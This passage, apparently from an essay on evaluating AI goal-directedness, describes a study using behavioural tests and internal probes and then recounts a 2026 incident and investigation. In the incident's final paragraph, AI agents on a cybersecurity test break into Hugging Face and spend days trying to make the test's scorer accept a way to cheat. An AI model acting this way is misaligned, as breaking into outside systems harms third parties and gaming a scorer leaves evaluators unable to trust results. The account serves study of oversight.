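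Behavioural tests can also be combined with tests of a system's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first checked an agent's basic abilities and then changed its environment in controlled ways. The agent's behaviour held up when the changes didn't make the task harder, and when it had to reach one goal on the way to another. It did worse on harder tasks, and features that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task affected it, as a flare affects a missile. The study then used probes, simple programs that try to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned about its task.

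A probe that finds such information would show that the agent represents something relevant to its goal. Fred Adams thought having a goal required an inner state of this kind. But the information could be present without affecting what the agent does, just as a thermostat's casing carries information about the room's temperature without controlling the heating. To find out whether the agent uses the information, researchers would have to alter the internal state and see whether the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

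In July 2026, investigators had to decide which of two motives explained a break-in by AI agents. The agents, which OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that they did this to steal the test's solutions. But they might also have broken in to learn how the test's scoring program worked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour, transcripts and messages to one another. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the investigators concluded the agents wanted to understand the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of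 agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Agents that could already cheat presumably had less use for the solutions than for knowledge of the scorer, so the order of events supports the investigators' conclusion. The transcripts alone could not have settled the matter because, according to noze, 7 per cent of those the investigators examined were spoofed.
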